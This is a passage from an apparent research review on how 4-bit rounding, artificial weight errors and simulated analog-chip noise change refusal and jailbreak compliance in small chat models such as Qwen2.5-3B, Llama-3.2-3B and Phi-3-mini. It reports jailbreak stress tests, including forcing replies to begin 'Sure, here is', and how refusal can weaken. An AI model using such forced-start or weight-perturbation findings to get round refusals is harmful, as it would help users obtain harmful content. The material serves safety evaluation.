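In the forced-start test, 4-bit rounding raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that the judge found harmful from 18.0% to 24.2%. The judge's label changed on 101 prompts, 68 times to harmful and 33 times the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, the two counts would typically have differed by about 10 (the square root of 101), not 35. For Llama-3.2-3B, 104 labels changed, but they split evenly, so the harmful share stayed the same.

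Qwen2.5-3B's shift was much higher under Kaya's hand labels, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much of the disagreement was over replies cut off at the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count replies only if they contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya counted any reply that had clearly begun to deliver it.

The sampling also makes the higher figure, 19.4 points, imprecise. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs in which the judge had rated the two replies differently, but only 25 of the 393 in which it had rated neither reply harmful, so each of those 25 represents almost sixteen pairs. The 101 pairs contribute only 4.4 points, and most of the rest comes from a net difference of about five pairs. A third measure, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, gave 11.0 points. It is fairly certain that this copy became more compliant after a forced start, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

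The free-start test gave the opposite result in a different model. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at its original precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a shift of −10.3 points. The 8-bit copy shifted by −1.3 points, which chance could explain. Kaya had seen the effect on 200 other prompts and predicted its direction before running these 400.

That might look like an improvement in safety, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, 15.2% compared with 9.5%. The measures of discrimination and threshold from signal detection theory show what happened. If every harmful request that the model did not fulfill counts as a refusal, the results are:

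| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | 9.5% | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 4-bit copy | 65.2% | 15.2% | 1.42 | 0.32 |

The copy distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before but refused more readily. This calculation is approximate because the judge used different scoring rules for harmful and harmless prompts. The rise in harmless refusals appeared in an exploratory test with 210 prompts, and refusals of XSTest's safe prompts hardly changed.

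Llama's shift nearly vanished when Kaya made its replies to the same jailbreak prompts begin with "Sure, here is". The rounding therefore seems to have affected how Llama starts a reply more than how it continues one.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either main test, with −1.6 points after a forced start and +3.8 after a free one. Its compliance had risen by 10 points on the 200 earlier prompts, which shows how much an effect can shrink on new prompts. The rounding may still have affected its refusals, because the 4-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style requests was 8.6 points lower.

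### Errors of the same size with a different pattern

To find out whether these shifts depended on the pattern of the rounding error, Kaya built matched perturbations, which are artificial errors of the same size as a real one. For each weight matrix *W*, the rounding error is

E = W_4bit − W

where W_4bit is the matrix after rounding. Adding *E* to the original recreates the 4-bit copy at full precision, and subtracting it gives a mirror image in which every error has the opposite sign. Kaya made three further copies by shuffling the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three by replacing them with Gaussian noise of the same norm in every row of the matrix. Two more copies used half and twice the real error.

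The table illustrates each change with invented errors in four weights. It also gives the measured shifts, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-3B after a forced start and Llama-3.2-3B after a free start.

| Copy | Example errors | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error, W + E | +3, −1, −2, +4 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror, W − E | −3, +1, +2, −4 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | −2, +4, +3, −1 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
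| Gaussian, three draws | +5, 0, −1, +2 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half, W + ½E | +1.5, −0.5, −1, +2 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double, W + 2E | +6, −2, −4, +8 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random copies shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both compatible with zero. The real 4-bit copies differed from these averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points, more than chance would explain. In the mirror copies, which reverse the 4-bit error, both shifts changed sign. Neither mirror copy differed significantly from the original on its own, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy.

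The shifts also grew with the size of the real error. From the mirror image to the doubled error, compliance changed almost linearly, rising by about 4.6 points per unit of *E* in Qwen2.5-3B and falling by about 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. A model that reacted the same way to any disturbance would not show this pattern, because the mirror image would shift its compliance in the same direction as the real error.

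The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B. Its shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, while its Gaussian copies averaged +2.5. Shuffling preserves the exact set of error values in each group, so those values may make this model refuse more regardless of where they fall, but three draws of each kind are too few to tell. The real and mirror shifts also don't cancel. Half their sum is −3.3 points, so up to a third of Llama's shift may not depend on the sign of the error.

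### Lost capability is a poor guide

Kaya measured each copy's loss of capability by how much less probability it gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. The loss is in natural-logarithm units per token, so a loss of 0.1 means the copy gives a typical token about 10% less probability. MXFP4 is another 4-bit format, and the AWQ method uses sample text to decide how to round.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B loss | Qwen2.5-3B shift | Llama-3.2-3B loss | Llama-3.2-3B shift |
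|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Half the 4-bit error | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| Standard 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random copies | 0.164 | +0.4 | 0.066 | −1.1 |
| MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

In the most striking case, the half-error copy of Llama-3.2-3B lost almost no capability by this measure, yet its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. The random copies lost about thirteen times as much capability, but their compliance rate hardly changed on average. A manufacturer that checked only how well a chip predicts text could therefore miss a change in refusal, or worry about a chip whose refusals were intact.

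The number of bits predicts the shifts no better. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly, although it changed 15.8% of labels in one and 11.5% in the other. At the same number of bits per weight, a version of the standard format shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points. Kaya also measured how far each copy's activations moved along the refusal direction, but this did not reliably predict the shifts either.

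Kaya ran no task benchmarks, so a test of mathematics or reasoning might track refusal better than this measure does. However, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that quality measures did not predict changes in refusal across a larger set of quantized models.

Capability itself depends on the pattern of an error as well as its size. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 8-bit rounding of weights and activations with artificial errors of the same size. The artificial errors did about as much damage as rounding in the BLOOM family of models but much more in the LLaMA family. It made little difference whether the artificial errors followed a bell curve or a flat distribution, but errors concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance, while errors proportional to each value did the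 least harm. Programming noise on IBM's phase-change chip is larger for large weights but still substantial for small ones, so its pattern falls between the most and least harmful for errors of its size.

### How a random error can have a consistent effect

For small errors, the change in a model's margin for refusing a particular request is approximately

Δm ≈ g_1·e_1 + g_2·e_2 + … + g_n·e_n

where e_1 is the error in the first weight and g_1 is how strongly the margin depends on that weight. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and halving every error halves it, which is roughly the pattern in Kaya's results. Over many random draws the sum averages zero. For any one draw, though, it is rarely exactly zero. If the margins of many requests depend on the weights in similar ways, a single draw can push most of those requests in the same direction.

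Research on other abilities supports the idea that one random draw can have a lasting effect. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested 500 randomly perturbed copies of language models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Copies that did best on one task tended to do worse on others, so the perturbations did not simply make the models better or worse overall.

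In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and created variants by adding a fixed set of random numbers to the scores from which it chooses its next token. Each set made certain tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely on every prompt. On most reasoning tasks, selecting the best variants and letting them vote improved results at least as much as perturbing all the weights. They also argue mathematically that small weight perturbations act mainly through the shifts they cause in these scores.

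Neither paper tested refusal, but the mechanism would apply to it too. If a chip's errors happened to lower the score of "I" or "Sorry" at the start of a reply, the model would be less likely to open with a refusal on many prompts. However, the explanation assumes small errors. Gan and Isola's main measurements used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which would be about 5% of a typical weight of 0.02.

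### From the average to a single chip

Two of the three copies of Llama-3.2-3B with Gaussian noise barely differed from the original, while the third complied with 6.5 percentage points more jailbreaks (95% interval 2.2 to 10.8). Programming an analog chip also adds a single random draw of noise, which stays fixed until someone reprograms the chip. A buyer gets the effect of that draw, not the average effect, so the main risk may be variation between chips rather than a general decline in refusal.

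The six random copies allow a rough estimate of this variation. Llama's shifts have a standard deviation of 5.0 points. The limited number of prompts would alone produce a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the variation between draws is about 4.5 points. If shifts across chips followed a bell curve with that standard deviation and an average of zero, about 1.3% of chips would comply with jailbreaks at least 10 points more often than the original. That would be about 13,000 in a million devices.

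Six draws are too few for a precise estimate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 points, which would put the share of such chips between less than one in a thousand and one in five. For Qwen2.5-3B, the six shifts varied only slightly more than would be expected from the choice of prompts alone, so the variation may be large in some models and negligible in others.

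Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* that average accuracy can hide rare chips that fail badly. They recommend reporting a low percentile instead, such as the accuracy that 99% of chips reach. The same measure would work for refusal.

They also searched for the most damaging combination of errors within the limits that programming allows. For some networks, this combination pushed the error rate close to 100%, a failure that had not appeared in 100,000 random simulations. Because such a combination may be too rare to occur in any real chip, Qin and colleagues prefer the percentile as a design target.

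Errors shared by every chip of a design don't average out across chips. The part of conductance drift that depends on the stored value, or rounding to sixteen target conductances, would act more like Kaya's real rounding error. Either could make every chip of a design more compliant, or every chip less so, and a manufacturer couldn't predict which from Kaya's results without testing.

Random noise may also have a nonzero average effect on some kinds of request. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreaks before noise was added, so its compliance could rise or fall. Models almost always refuse AdvBench requests, which leaves compliance little room to fall. Suppose that the margins of a set of requests follow a bell curve, and that noise changes them by random amounts with the same spread as the margins. Compliance would rise only from 45% to 46%, but from 2% to 7%. This may be one reason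 why weight noise raised attack success in Llama-3-8B when Liu and colleagues tested requests that the model mostly refused.

The other main limit on the comparison is the size of the errors. Rounding changed the weights in Kaya's two matched-perturbation tests by about 9% of their size, while the phase-change chip's programming noise is roughly 17% to 26%. If the effect of random noise grew in proportion to its size, the variation between chips would be two to three times as large as in the estimate above. But Kaya tested proportional growth only for the real rounding error, and only up to twice its size. At 25% noise in the tests by Peng and colleagues, Llama 2 was already near the edge of its safety basin, where refusal can collapse instead of shifting by a few points.

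## What has been measured under analog noise

Kaya's random copies suggest that individual chips could differ in how often they refuse, but that study used digital hardware and smaller errors than a phase-change chip's. Only one published study appears to have tested refusal under noise measured on an analog chip. In that study, Büchel and colleagues simulated the programming noise of IBM's phase-change chip in two small chat models, Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and gave them the XSTest prompts. They also measured capability under the same kind of noise. Refusal did not fall faster than arithmetic performance in either model.

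### How the test worked

Büchel and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each model, drawing each copy's errors at random from the formula fitted to IBM's chip. Each copy answered the XSTest prompts in up to 512 tokens, and GPT-4 classified every reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal.

They also retrained both models to tolerate noise, but the results in this section are for the models as their developers released them. The XSTest runs added only programming noise to these models, with no read noise, drift, or converter rounding of activations. The test therefore isolates the fixed error that a chip would have just after programming.

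The simulation was harsher than real hardware in one respect, because it used a single scale for all the weights in a layer, which makes outliers more damaging. When Büchel and colleagues gave each tile of 512 by 512 weights its own scale, Phi-3-mini's average benchmark score under noise rose by 1.8 points. They did not repeat XSTest with per-tile scales.

### Refusal compared with capability

The capability tests included nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, one of which was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A separate test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its reply. The IFEval scores here are the share of prompts on which the model followed all of the instructions. The noisy scores are averages over the ten draws.

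| Model | Measure | Original | With noise | Change in points | Change relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Harmful requests refused | 82.0% | 73.3% | −8.7 | −11% |
| | Nine-benchmark average | 70.0% | 62.0% | −8.0 | −11% |
| | GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | −21.4 | −27% |
| | IFEval | 51.9% | 44.8% | −7.2 | −14% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful requests refused | 77.0% | 79.1% | +2.1 | +3% |
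| | Nine-benchmark average | 45.5% | 35.7% | −9.8 | −22% |
| | GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% | −23.2 | −51% |
| | IFEval | 49.5% | 37.7% | −11.9 | −24% |

Llama-3.2-1B lost half its arithmetic score and a quarter of its instruction-following score, while its refusal rate hardly changed. The first view predicts the opposite. Phi-3-mini refused fewer harmful requests, but its arithmetic score fell more than twice as much as its refusal rate by either measure.

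Whether Phi-3-mini's refusal held up better than its other abilities depends on the benchmark. Refusal fell by more points than the scores on six of the nine benchmarks. But a model can score well above zero on seven of the nine by guessing. Büchel and colleagues list a guessing score for every benchmark, and these average about 24%. Counting only the part of each score above that level, Phi-3-mini lost 17% of its average capability and Llama-3.2-1B lost 45%. On this basis, Phi-3-mini's refusal held up better than all but two of the nine benchmarks, both of which test school science.

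Noise reduced scores even more on harder mathematics. Büchel and colleagues also tested the released models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this time rounding the inputs to each layer to 8 bits. When the models gave one answer per problem, noise lowered Phi-3-mini's score from 35.2% to 18.3% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 25.9% to 8.1%, relative losses of 48% and 69%.

These results fit the argument that noise has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a refusal. They also fit the idea of a safety basin, since on average neither model's refusal collapsed under noise about a quarter of the weights' size. However, Büchel and colleagues tested only this noise level on XSTest, so their results cannot show where the edge of either model's basin lies.

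### Discrimination and threshold

The harmless prompts help to explain why Phi-3-mini refused less. Noise also reduced its refusals of harmless prompts, from 18.4% to 11.4%. In Llama-3.2-1B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 11.4%. In the signal detection formulas, the original Phi-3-mini's two refusal rates correspond to positions of 0.915 and −0.900 on the standard bell curve, so

d′ = 0.915 − (−0.900) = 1.82

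c = −½ (0.915 − 0.900) = −0.01

The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0% | 18.4% | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Phi-3-mini, with noise | 73.3% (±6.7) | 11.4% (±4.4) | 1.83 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 77.0% | 8.0% | 2.14 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with noise | 79.1% (±8.7) | 11.4% (±4.1) | 2.01 | 0.20 |

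The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten draws. Phi-3-mini distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but its refusal threshold rose, so it refused fewer requests of both kinds. Llama-3.2-1B's threshold fell, so it refused slightly more of both, and it may have become slightly worse at distinguishing them. Noise from the same chip mainly moved the threshold, but in opposite directions in the two models. 4-bit rounding had a similarly mixed effect on Kaya's models.

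The evidence is much stronger for Phi-3-mini than for Llama-3.2-1B. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of ten. Phi-3-mini's refusals of harmful requests fell by about four standard errors, and its refusals of harmless requests by about five. Llama-3.2-1B's refusals of harmful requests rose by less than one standard error, and its threshold fell by only about two. The apparent fall in *d′*, from 2.14 to 2.01, is about as large as chance alone would typically produce.

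Averaging also makes discrimination look slightly worse than it is. If every noisy copy of Llama-3.2-1B had a *d′* of 2.14 but a different threshold, calculating *d′* from the averaged refusal rates would give a result roughly 0.04 to 0.09 too low, because *d′* is not a linear function of those rates. Calculating *d′* and *c* for each copy and then averaging them would be better, but this requires each copy's two refusal rates, and Büchel and colleagues report only the averages and standard deviations.

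The scoring rules also complicate the results because they count a partial refusal against the model on both harmful and harmless prompts. Büchel and colleagues assume that GPT-4 would classify a reply without a reasonable answer as a partial refusal, so a model that wrote more nonsense under noise would appear to refuse fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones. Phi-3-mini refused fewer of both, so nonsense cannot explain the whole change, and the rise in its threshold for refusing is probably real. Nonsense could explain why Llama-3.2-1B refused more harmless prompts.

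The measured refusal rate can also depend on the judge. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) ran XSTest on two language models that fill in masked text, and found that a phrase search and a safety classifier gave different refusal rates for the same replies. Büchel and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4's labels against human labels.

### Differences between noisy copies

The noisy copies' refusal rates differed considerably, with standard deviations of 6.7 and 8.7 points. All ten copies of a model answered the same prompts, so the choice of prompts did not cause the differences. If each prompt's result changed independently, the refusal rate would vary by at most about 3 points, so most of the variation must come from errors that shifted the results of many prompts in the same direction.

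Removing those 3 points leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points for Phi-3-mini and 8 for Llama-3.2-1B. The estimate from Kaya's Gaussian and shuffled copies of Llama-3.2-3B was 4.5 points, with errors about a third as large. The models and kinds of prompt differ, but both estimates suggest that chips running the same model could have noticeably different refusal rates.

If refusal rates across copies follow a bell curve, about one in forty copies of Phi-3-mini would refuse fewer than 60% of the harmful prompts, compared with 82% for the original. About one in ten would refuse more than the original. About 40% of Llama-3.2-1B copies would refuse fewer harmful prompts than the original, even though the average copy refuses slightly more. These estimates are rough because ten draws give little information about rare copies.

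No copy of either model stopped refusing altogether in the ten draws. In any set of ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the average, so the worst copy of either model must have refused at least 53% of the harmful prompts. However, ten draws give 99% confidence only that fewer than 37% of all copies would fall below 53%.

Refusal also varied more than arithmetic in one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B. Its GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across draws, about a fifth of the standard deviation of its refusal rate. In Phi-3-mini, arithmetic varied more, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points for GSM8K and 6.7 for refusal. A manufacturer that checked each chip with arithmetic problems might find that all its copies of Llama-3.2-1B were about equally damaged, although their refusal rates differed widely.

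Some prompts are probably much more vulnerable to analog noise than others, as some images are for image classifiers. In *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a classifier's loss curves when an image changes slightly, then simulated analog errors and counted the images that only the analog version got wrong. In one network, the analog version failed on 1.3% of images in the lowest tenth by curvature and 13.8% of those in the highest tenth. The vulnerable images were often blurred, partly hidden or taken from an unusual angle.

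The equivalent for refusal might be a request whose harmful purpose is unclear, though nobody seems to have tested this. Büchel and colleagues do not report which prompts the noise affected, so Phi-3-mini's average loss of 8.7 points could come from a few prompts that almost every copy stopped refusing, or from many prompts, with different copies failing on different ones. A developer could fix a few consistent failures before release, but would have to test each chip if the failures varied from chip to chip.

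### Other measurements of capability

Studies that measured only capability help show whether the losses in Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B are typical. *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of resistive memory, which stores each value in the electrical resistance of a cell. The researchers divided each weight matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and added Gaussian noise in proportion to the largest weight in each block. They also flipped a small share of the bits that encode each weight, to imitate stuck cells. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

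| Noise (% of largest weight in block) | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or bit flips | 57.1% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 53.6% | 23.7% | 40.5% |
| 1.5 | 49.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% |
| 2.0 | 39.8% | 14.7% | 11.4% |

At the highest noise level, the model lost 30% of its score in instruction following and 78% in mathematics. The largest of 4,096 weights drawn from a bell curve is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so noise of 2% of the largest weight is about 8% of a typical weight. This is well below the estimated noise of IBM's chip, and these losses agree with Altaf's finding that small perturbations can ruin a model of this size. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 74.0% to 19.0% on MATH-500 at the same noise level.

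How the model fails matters for refusal tests. GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so guessing would earn 25%. A score of 14.7% suggests that the model often gave no valid answer. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where missing final answers made up 5% of the mistakes at the lowest noise level and 52% at the highest. The damaged model often repeated phrases at great length, which raised the estimated energy per problem from 0.04 to 2.63 joules, more than the 1.43 joules of an ordinary graphics processor. A model in this state might neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it.

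In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) reported smaller losses for the two models that Büchel and colleagues tested. They used IBM's simulator to combine programming noise, read noise, drift, output noise and converter rounding. At low, medium and high settings, Phi-3-mini lost 1.3, 2.6 and 7.1 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and Llama-3.2-1B lost 1.4, 2.6 and 6.4 points.

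For Phi-3-mini, the medium result is close to the 2.1 points it lost on ARC-Easy in the simulation by Büchel and colleagues. The two studies' results differ widely for Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 16.8 points in the Büchel simulation. One likely reason is that Rahman and Qian split the matrices into tiles and gave each column its own scale, which limits the effect of outliers. They also used an 8-bit version of the model and gave no worked examples in the prompt. Given this gap, no single simulation should be taken as the effect of analog hardware on a model. Llama-3.2-1B's refusals might also have changed less, or in another direction, under Rahman and Qian's settings.

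### Which parts of the model are sensitive

Rahman and Qian also tested which weight matrices are most sensitive to noise by making one type noisy at a time and keeping the rest exact. The most sensitive were the query, key and value matrices, which control attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on information from other tokens. Query and key matrices determine which tokens it draws on, and value matrices determine what it takes from them. The feed-forward matrices were more robust.

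In RoBERTa, a model for analyzing text, noise changed attention more in later layers and generally spread it over more tokens. *ABNAT* (2026), which covers vision models, language models and models that combine the two, likewise reports that the distortion builds up with depth. It also reports that the distortion differs between attention heads, which each compute attention separately and in parallel.

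These results are relevant to the activation-noise experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which left the attention matrices exact. On an analog chip, noise in those matrices could in principle make refusal less accurate, because the model has to carry information about a harmful word from the request to the position where its reply begins. In XSTest, a single word often separates a safe prompt from an unsafe one.

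Büchel and colleagues included noise in the attention matrices, and Phi-3-mini still distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones as well as it did without noise. Any loss of this kind must therefore have been small at that noise level, at least on short prompts. XSTest does not test whether the model would still detect a harmful instruction in a long document, where attention has to select from many more tokens.

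The early layers may matter most for the final answer, since an error there affects every later layer, even if the attention patterns of the later layers change more. Wu and colleagues ran two noisy copies of a group of seven layers and averaged their outputs. Doing this for the first seven layers raised Qwen3-0.6B's MATH-500 score from 11.4% to 17.7% at the highest noise level, while doing it for the last seven did not help. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that noise in the first few layers did most of the damage to refusal.

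### Errors in the first tokens

The order in which a model writes tokens also influences how far an error spreads. Most chat models cannot change a token once they have written it. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA-8B fill in masked text over many rounds and can start with the tokens they are most confident about. On physical analog chips, LLaDA-8B lost much less of its mathematics score than Llama-3 8B did, and Feng and colleagues investigated why.

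They first considered whether the many rounds might average out the noise. In simulation, they compared a fixed set of weight errors with a new set in every round. If averaging were the explanation, new errors should help, but they gave no consistent advantage. In a second experiment, they forced small diffusion models to settle on a token either in the first round or after eight rounds. Early choices, made with little context, did more lasting damage. In a model with 45 million weights, the mismatch measured afterward was 0.84 for early choices and 0.27 for later ones. In a model with 125 million, it was 0.85 and 0.30.

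The number of rounds also had a large effect on the analog cluster. With 64 rounds, LLaDA-8B lost 40% of its digital score on GSM8K. With 512 rounds, it lost 4% but used nearly eight times the energy.

This is another reason to think noise could undo a refusal at its first word, since a model that writes from left to right chooses that word without the rest of the reply to guide it. A diffusion model could in theory choose other parts of the refusal before the opening words.

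But Feng and colleagues measured how well the models reasoned and predicted text, not how they answered harmful requests. Their analysis also showed that noise alone rarely determines which token a model picks. Noise reduced the difference in log-probability between the correct token and the strongest alternative by at most 0.54, which divides the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.7 at most. A token that was 100 times as likely as the strongest alternative would still be at least about 58 times as likely, so only close choices would change. Noise of this strength would seldom stop a model from opening with a refusal if it strongly prefers to do so.

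Robust math performance does not imply robust refusal in diffusion models either. *The Tokens Strike Back* tested the diffusion model Dream on ordinary digital hardware. With the same weights, 6.9% of its replies to XSTest's unsafe prompts were harmful under one modified sampling procedure, and none were under the standard one. A diffusion model on an analog chip would need its own refusal test, run with the same number of sampling rounds as the product.

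### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured refusal under conductance drift. Büchel and colleagues simulated up to a year of drift, along with programming and read noise, but they tested only Phi-3-mini, and only on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MedQA uses medical exam questions, and ARC-C uses the harder school science questions from the same collection as ARC-Easy.

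| Time after programming | MedQA | Arc-C |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no noise | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| One minute | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| One hour | 43.7% | 81.6% |
| One day | 40.8% | 79.0% |
| One month | 35.8% | 72.7% |
| One year | 29.3% | 58.9% |

Guessing would earn about 22% on MedQA and 27% on Arc-C. Measured by its scores above those levels, the model had lost three quarters of its medical knowledge after a year but kept more than half its ability in school science. It could still have helped someone with a harmful request, and its refusal rate at that point is unknown. Programming noise had already shifted its refusal threshold at the start of the year, and drift could add to that shift or reverse it.

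Other work on drift has the same gap. *VeRA+* (2026) simulates up to ten years of drift in resistive memory but measures only how accurately networks classify images and text. Accuracy fell much faster on harder tasks than on easier ones. A sentiment classifier is a poor substitute for a chat model that decides whether to help, so this result is only weak evidence that refusal would fail on ambiguous requests before blunt ones.

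Refusal is also untested under stronger noise. When Büchel and colleagues multiplied the programming noise by 1.5 and by 2, Phi-3-mini's average on nine benchmarks fell to 50.1% and 33.6%. At twice the noise, the model scored not far above guessing, so it could give little harmful help. Noise at 1.5 times is more worrying. The error there is nearly 40% of the weights' size, and Peng and colleagues found that refusal in Llama 2 could fail at errors of 25% to 40% while the text stayed fluent. If refusal ever collapses before capability in Phi-3-mini, it may do so in this range, where nobody has run XSTest. Nobody has tested refusal under noise fitted to a resistive-memory chip either, though the model averaged 59.7% on the benchmarks under that noise.

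There also seem to be no results for jailbreak prompts under analog noise. This is a serious omission because the largest shift Kaya found in a Llama model was on jailbreaks, while the model's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts hardly changed. An analog copy could therefore pass XSTest and still be much easier or harder to jailbreak than the original. No one has reported how often a model on a chip with read noise changes its answer when a user repeats the same harmful request.

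Both models with refusal results are small, at about 1 billion and 3.8 billion weights. Larger models tend to tolerate more noise, but the refusal results for these two changed in opposite directions, so they give little basis for predicting how a third model would behave.

Nobody appears to have published a refusal test on a physical analog chip. The sixteen-chip cluster used by Feng and colleagues could probably run one, since it has already answered school mathematics problems with Llama-3 8B. XSTest has fewer prompts than GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and most refusals are shorter than a worked solution. Running XSTest on the cluster would show how that set of chips behaves, but measuring how much the refusal rate varies would require reprogramming them several times.

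## Whether quantization and pruning results carry over to analog chips

Researchers have tested refusal in many quantized models and some pruned ones. Rounding and pruning can change a model's weights by about as much as an analog chip's noise does, so these tests might help fill the gaps in the analog evidence. But audits of quantized models have produced conflicting results, sometimes for the same model. Some of the damage they report may also come from steps that aren't part of writing a model onto a chip.

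### Refusal compared with text quality and accuracy

Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six small models, including six formats from the program llama.cpp, with roughly two to eight bits per weight, and 4-bit copies made with AWQ and GPTQ. Both methods use sample text. AWQ uses it to find the weights that most need protection, while GPTQ rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the rest to make up for the error. Kadadekar tested refusal on AdvBench requests and scored text quality in three ways, including BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text.

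In nine copies, quality improved or fell by no more than two points while refusal fell by at least ten. A tenth copy, the 2-bit Mistral, narrowly missed being included because its quality fell by slightly more than two points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
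| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit (llama.cpp) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2-bit (llama.cpp) | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit (llama.cpp) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The largest losses of refusal are the hardest to interpret. Rounding is unlikely to have improved a model's writing by eight points, and Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), a project report with the same figures, attributes the apparent gains in the Llama copies to degenerate output. The two language models that judged the replies had to label each one as refusal or compliance, even if it was nonsense. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B may have lost capability as well as refusal.

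The results for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are better evidence. Versions quantized with AWQ and GPTQ refused 12 to 23 points less often, while BERTScore changed by no more than 1.5 points. Refusal therefore fell more than text quality, but BERTScore only measures similarity to a reference text, so it does not show whether the models could still solve problems.

The quantization format affected refusal rates more than the number of bits did. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change in refusal rate was 57 percentage points among the AWQ copies, 51 among the GPTQ copies, and less than 3 among copies in llama.cpp's 4-bit Q4_K_M format. The Q4_K_M result depends on how refusals are counted, though. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, the refusal rate found by searching for refusal phrases differed from the judge's by 65 points.

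Kaya also tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got different results. The GPTQ copy's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.2 percentage points lower than the original's, and the AWQ copy showed no clear change. Kaya used different prompts and conversion software, either of which could explain the disagreement. The conversion can also fail. Kaya had to discard a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because it gave a typical token in the original model's replies less than one ten-thousandth of the probability that the original did. A result for "GPTQ at 4 bits" therefore applies to the copy tested, not to the method in general.

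A study of medical models, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), measured capability more directly. It tested five models on multiple-choice questions and on harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, a relative loss of 18%, although its accuracy held up better than that of any other model in the study. Its refusal rate fell faster than its accuracy, as it did in the 4-bit copy of Llama-3-8B that Liu and colleagues tested. Meditron-7B's refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, a large relative loss but a small absolute one. Before quantization, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models, a much larger difference than any effect of quantization.

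### Audits of many models

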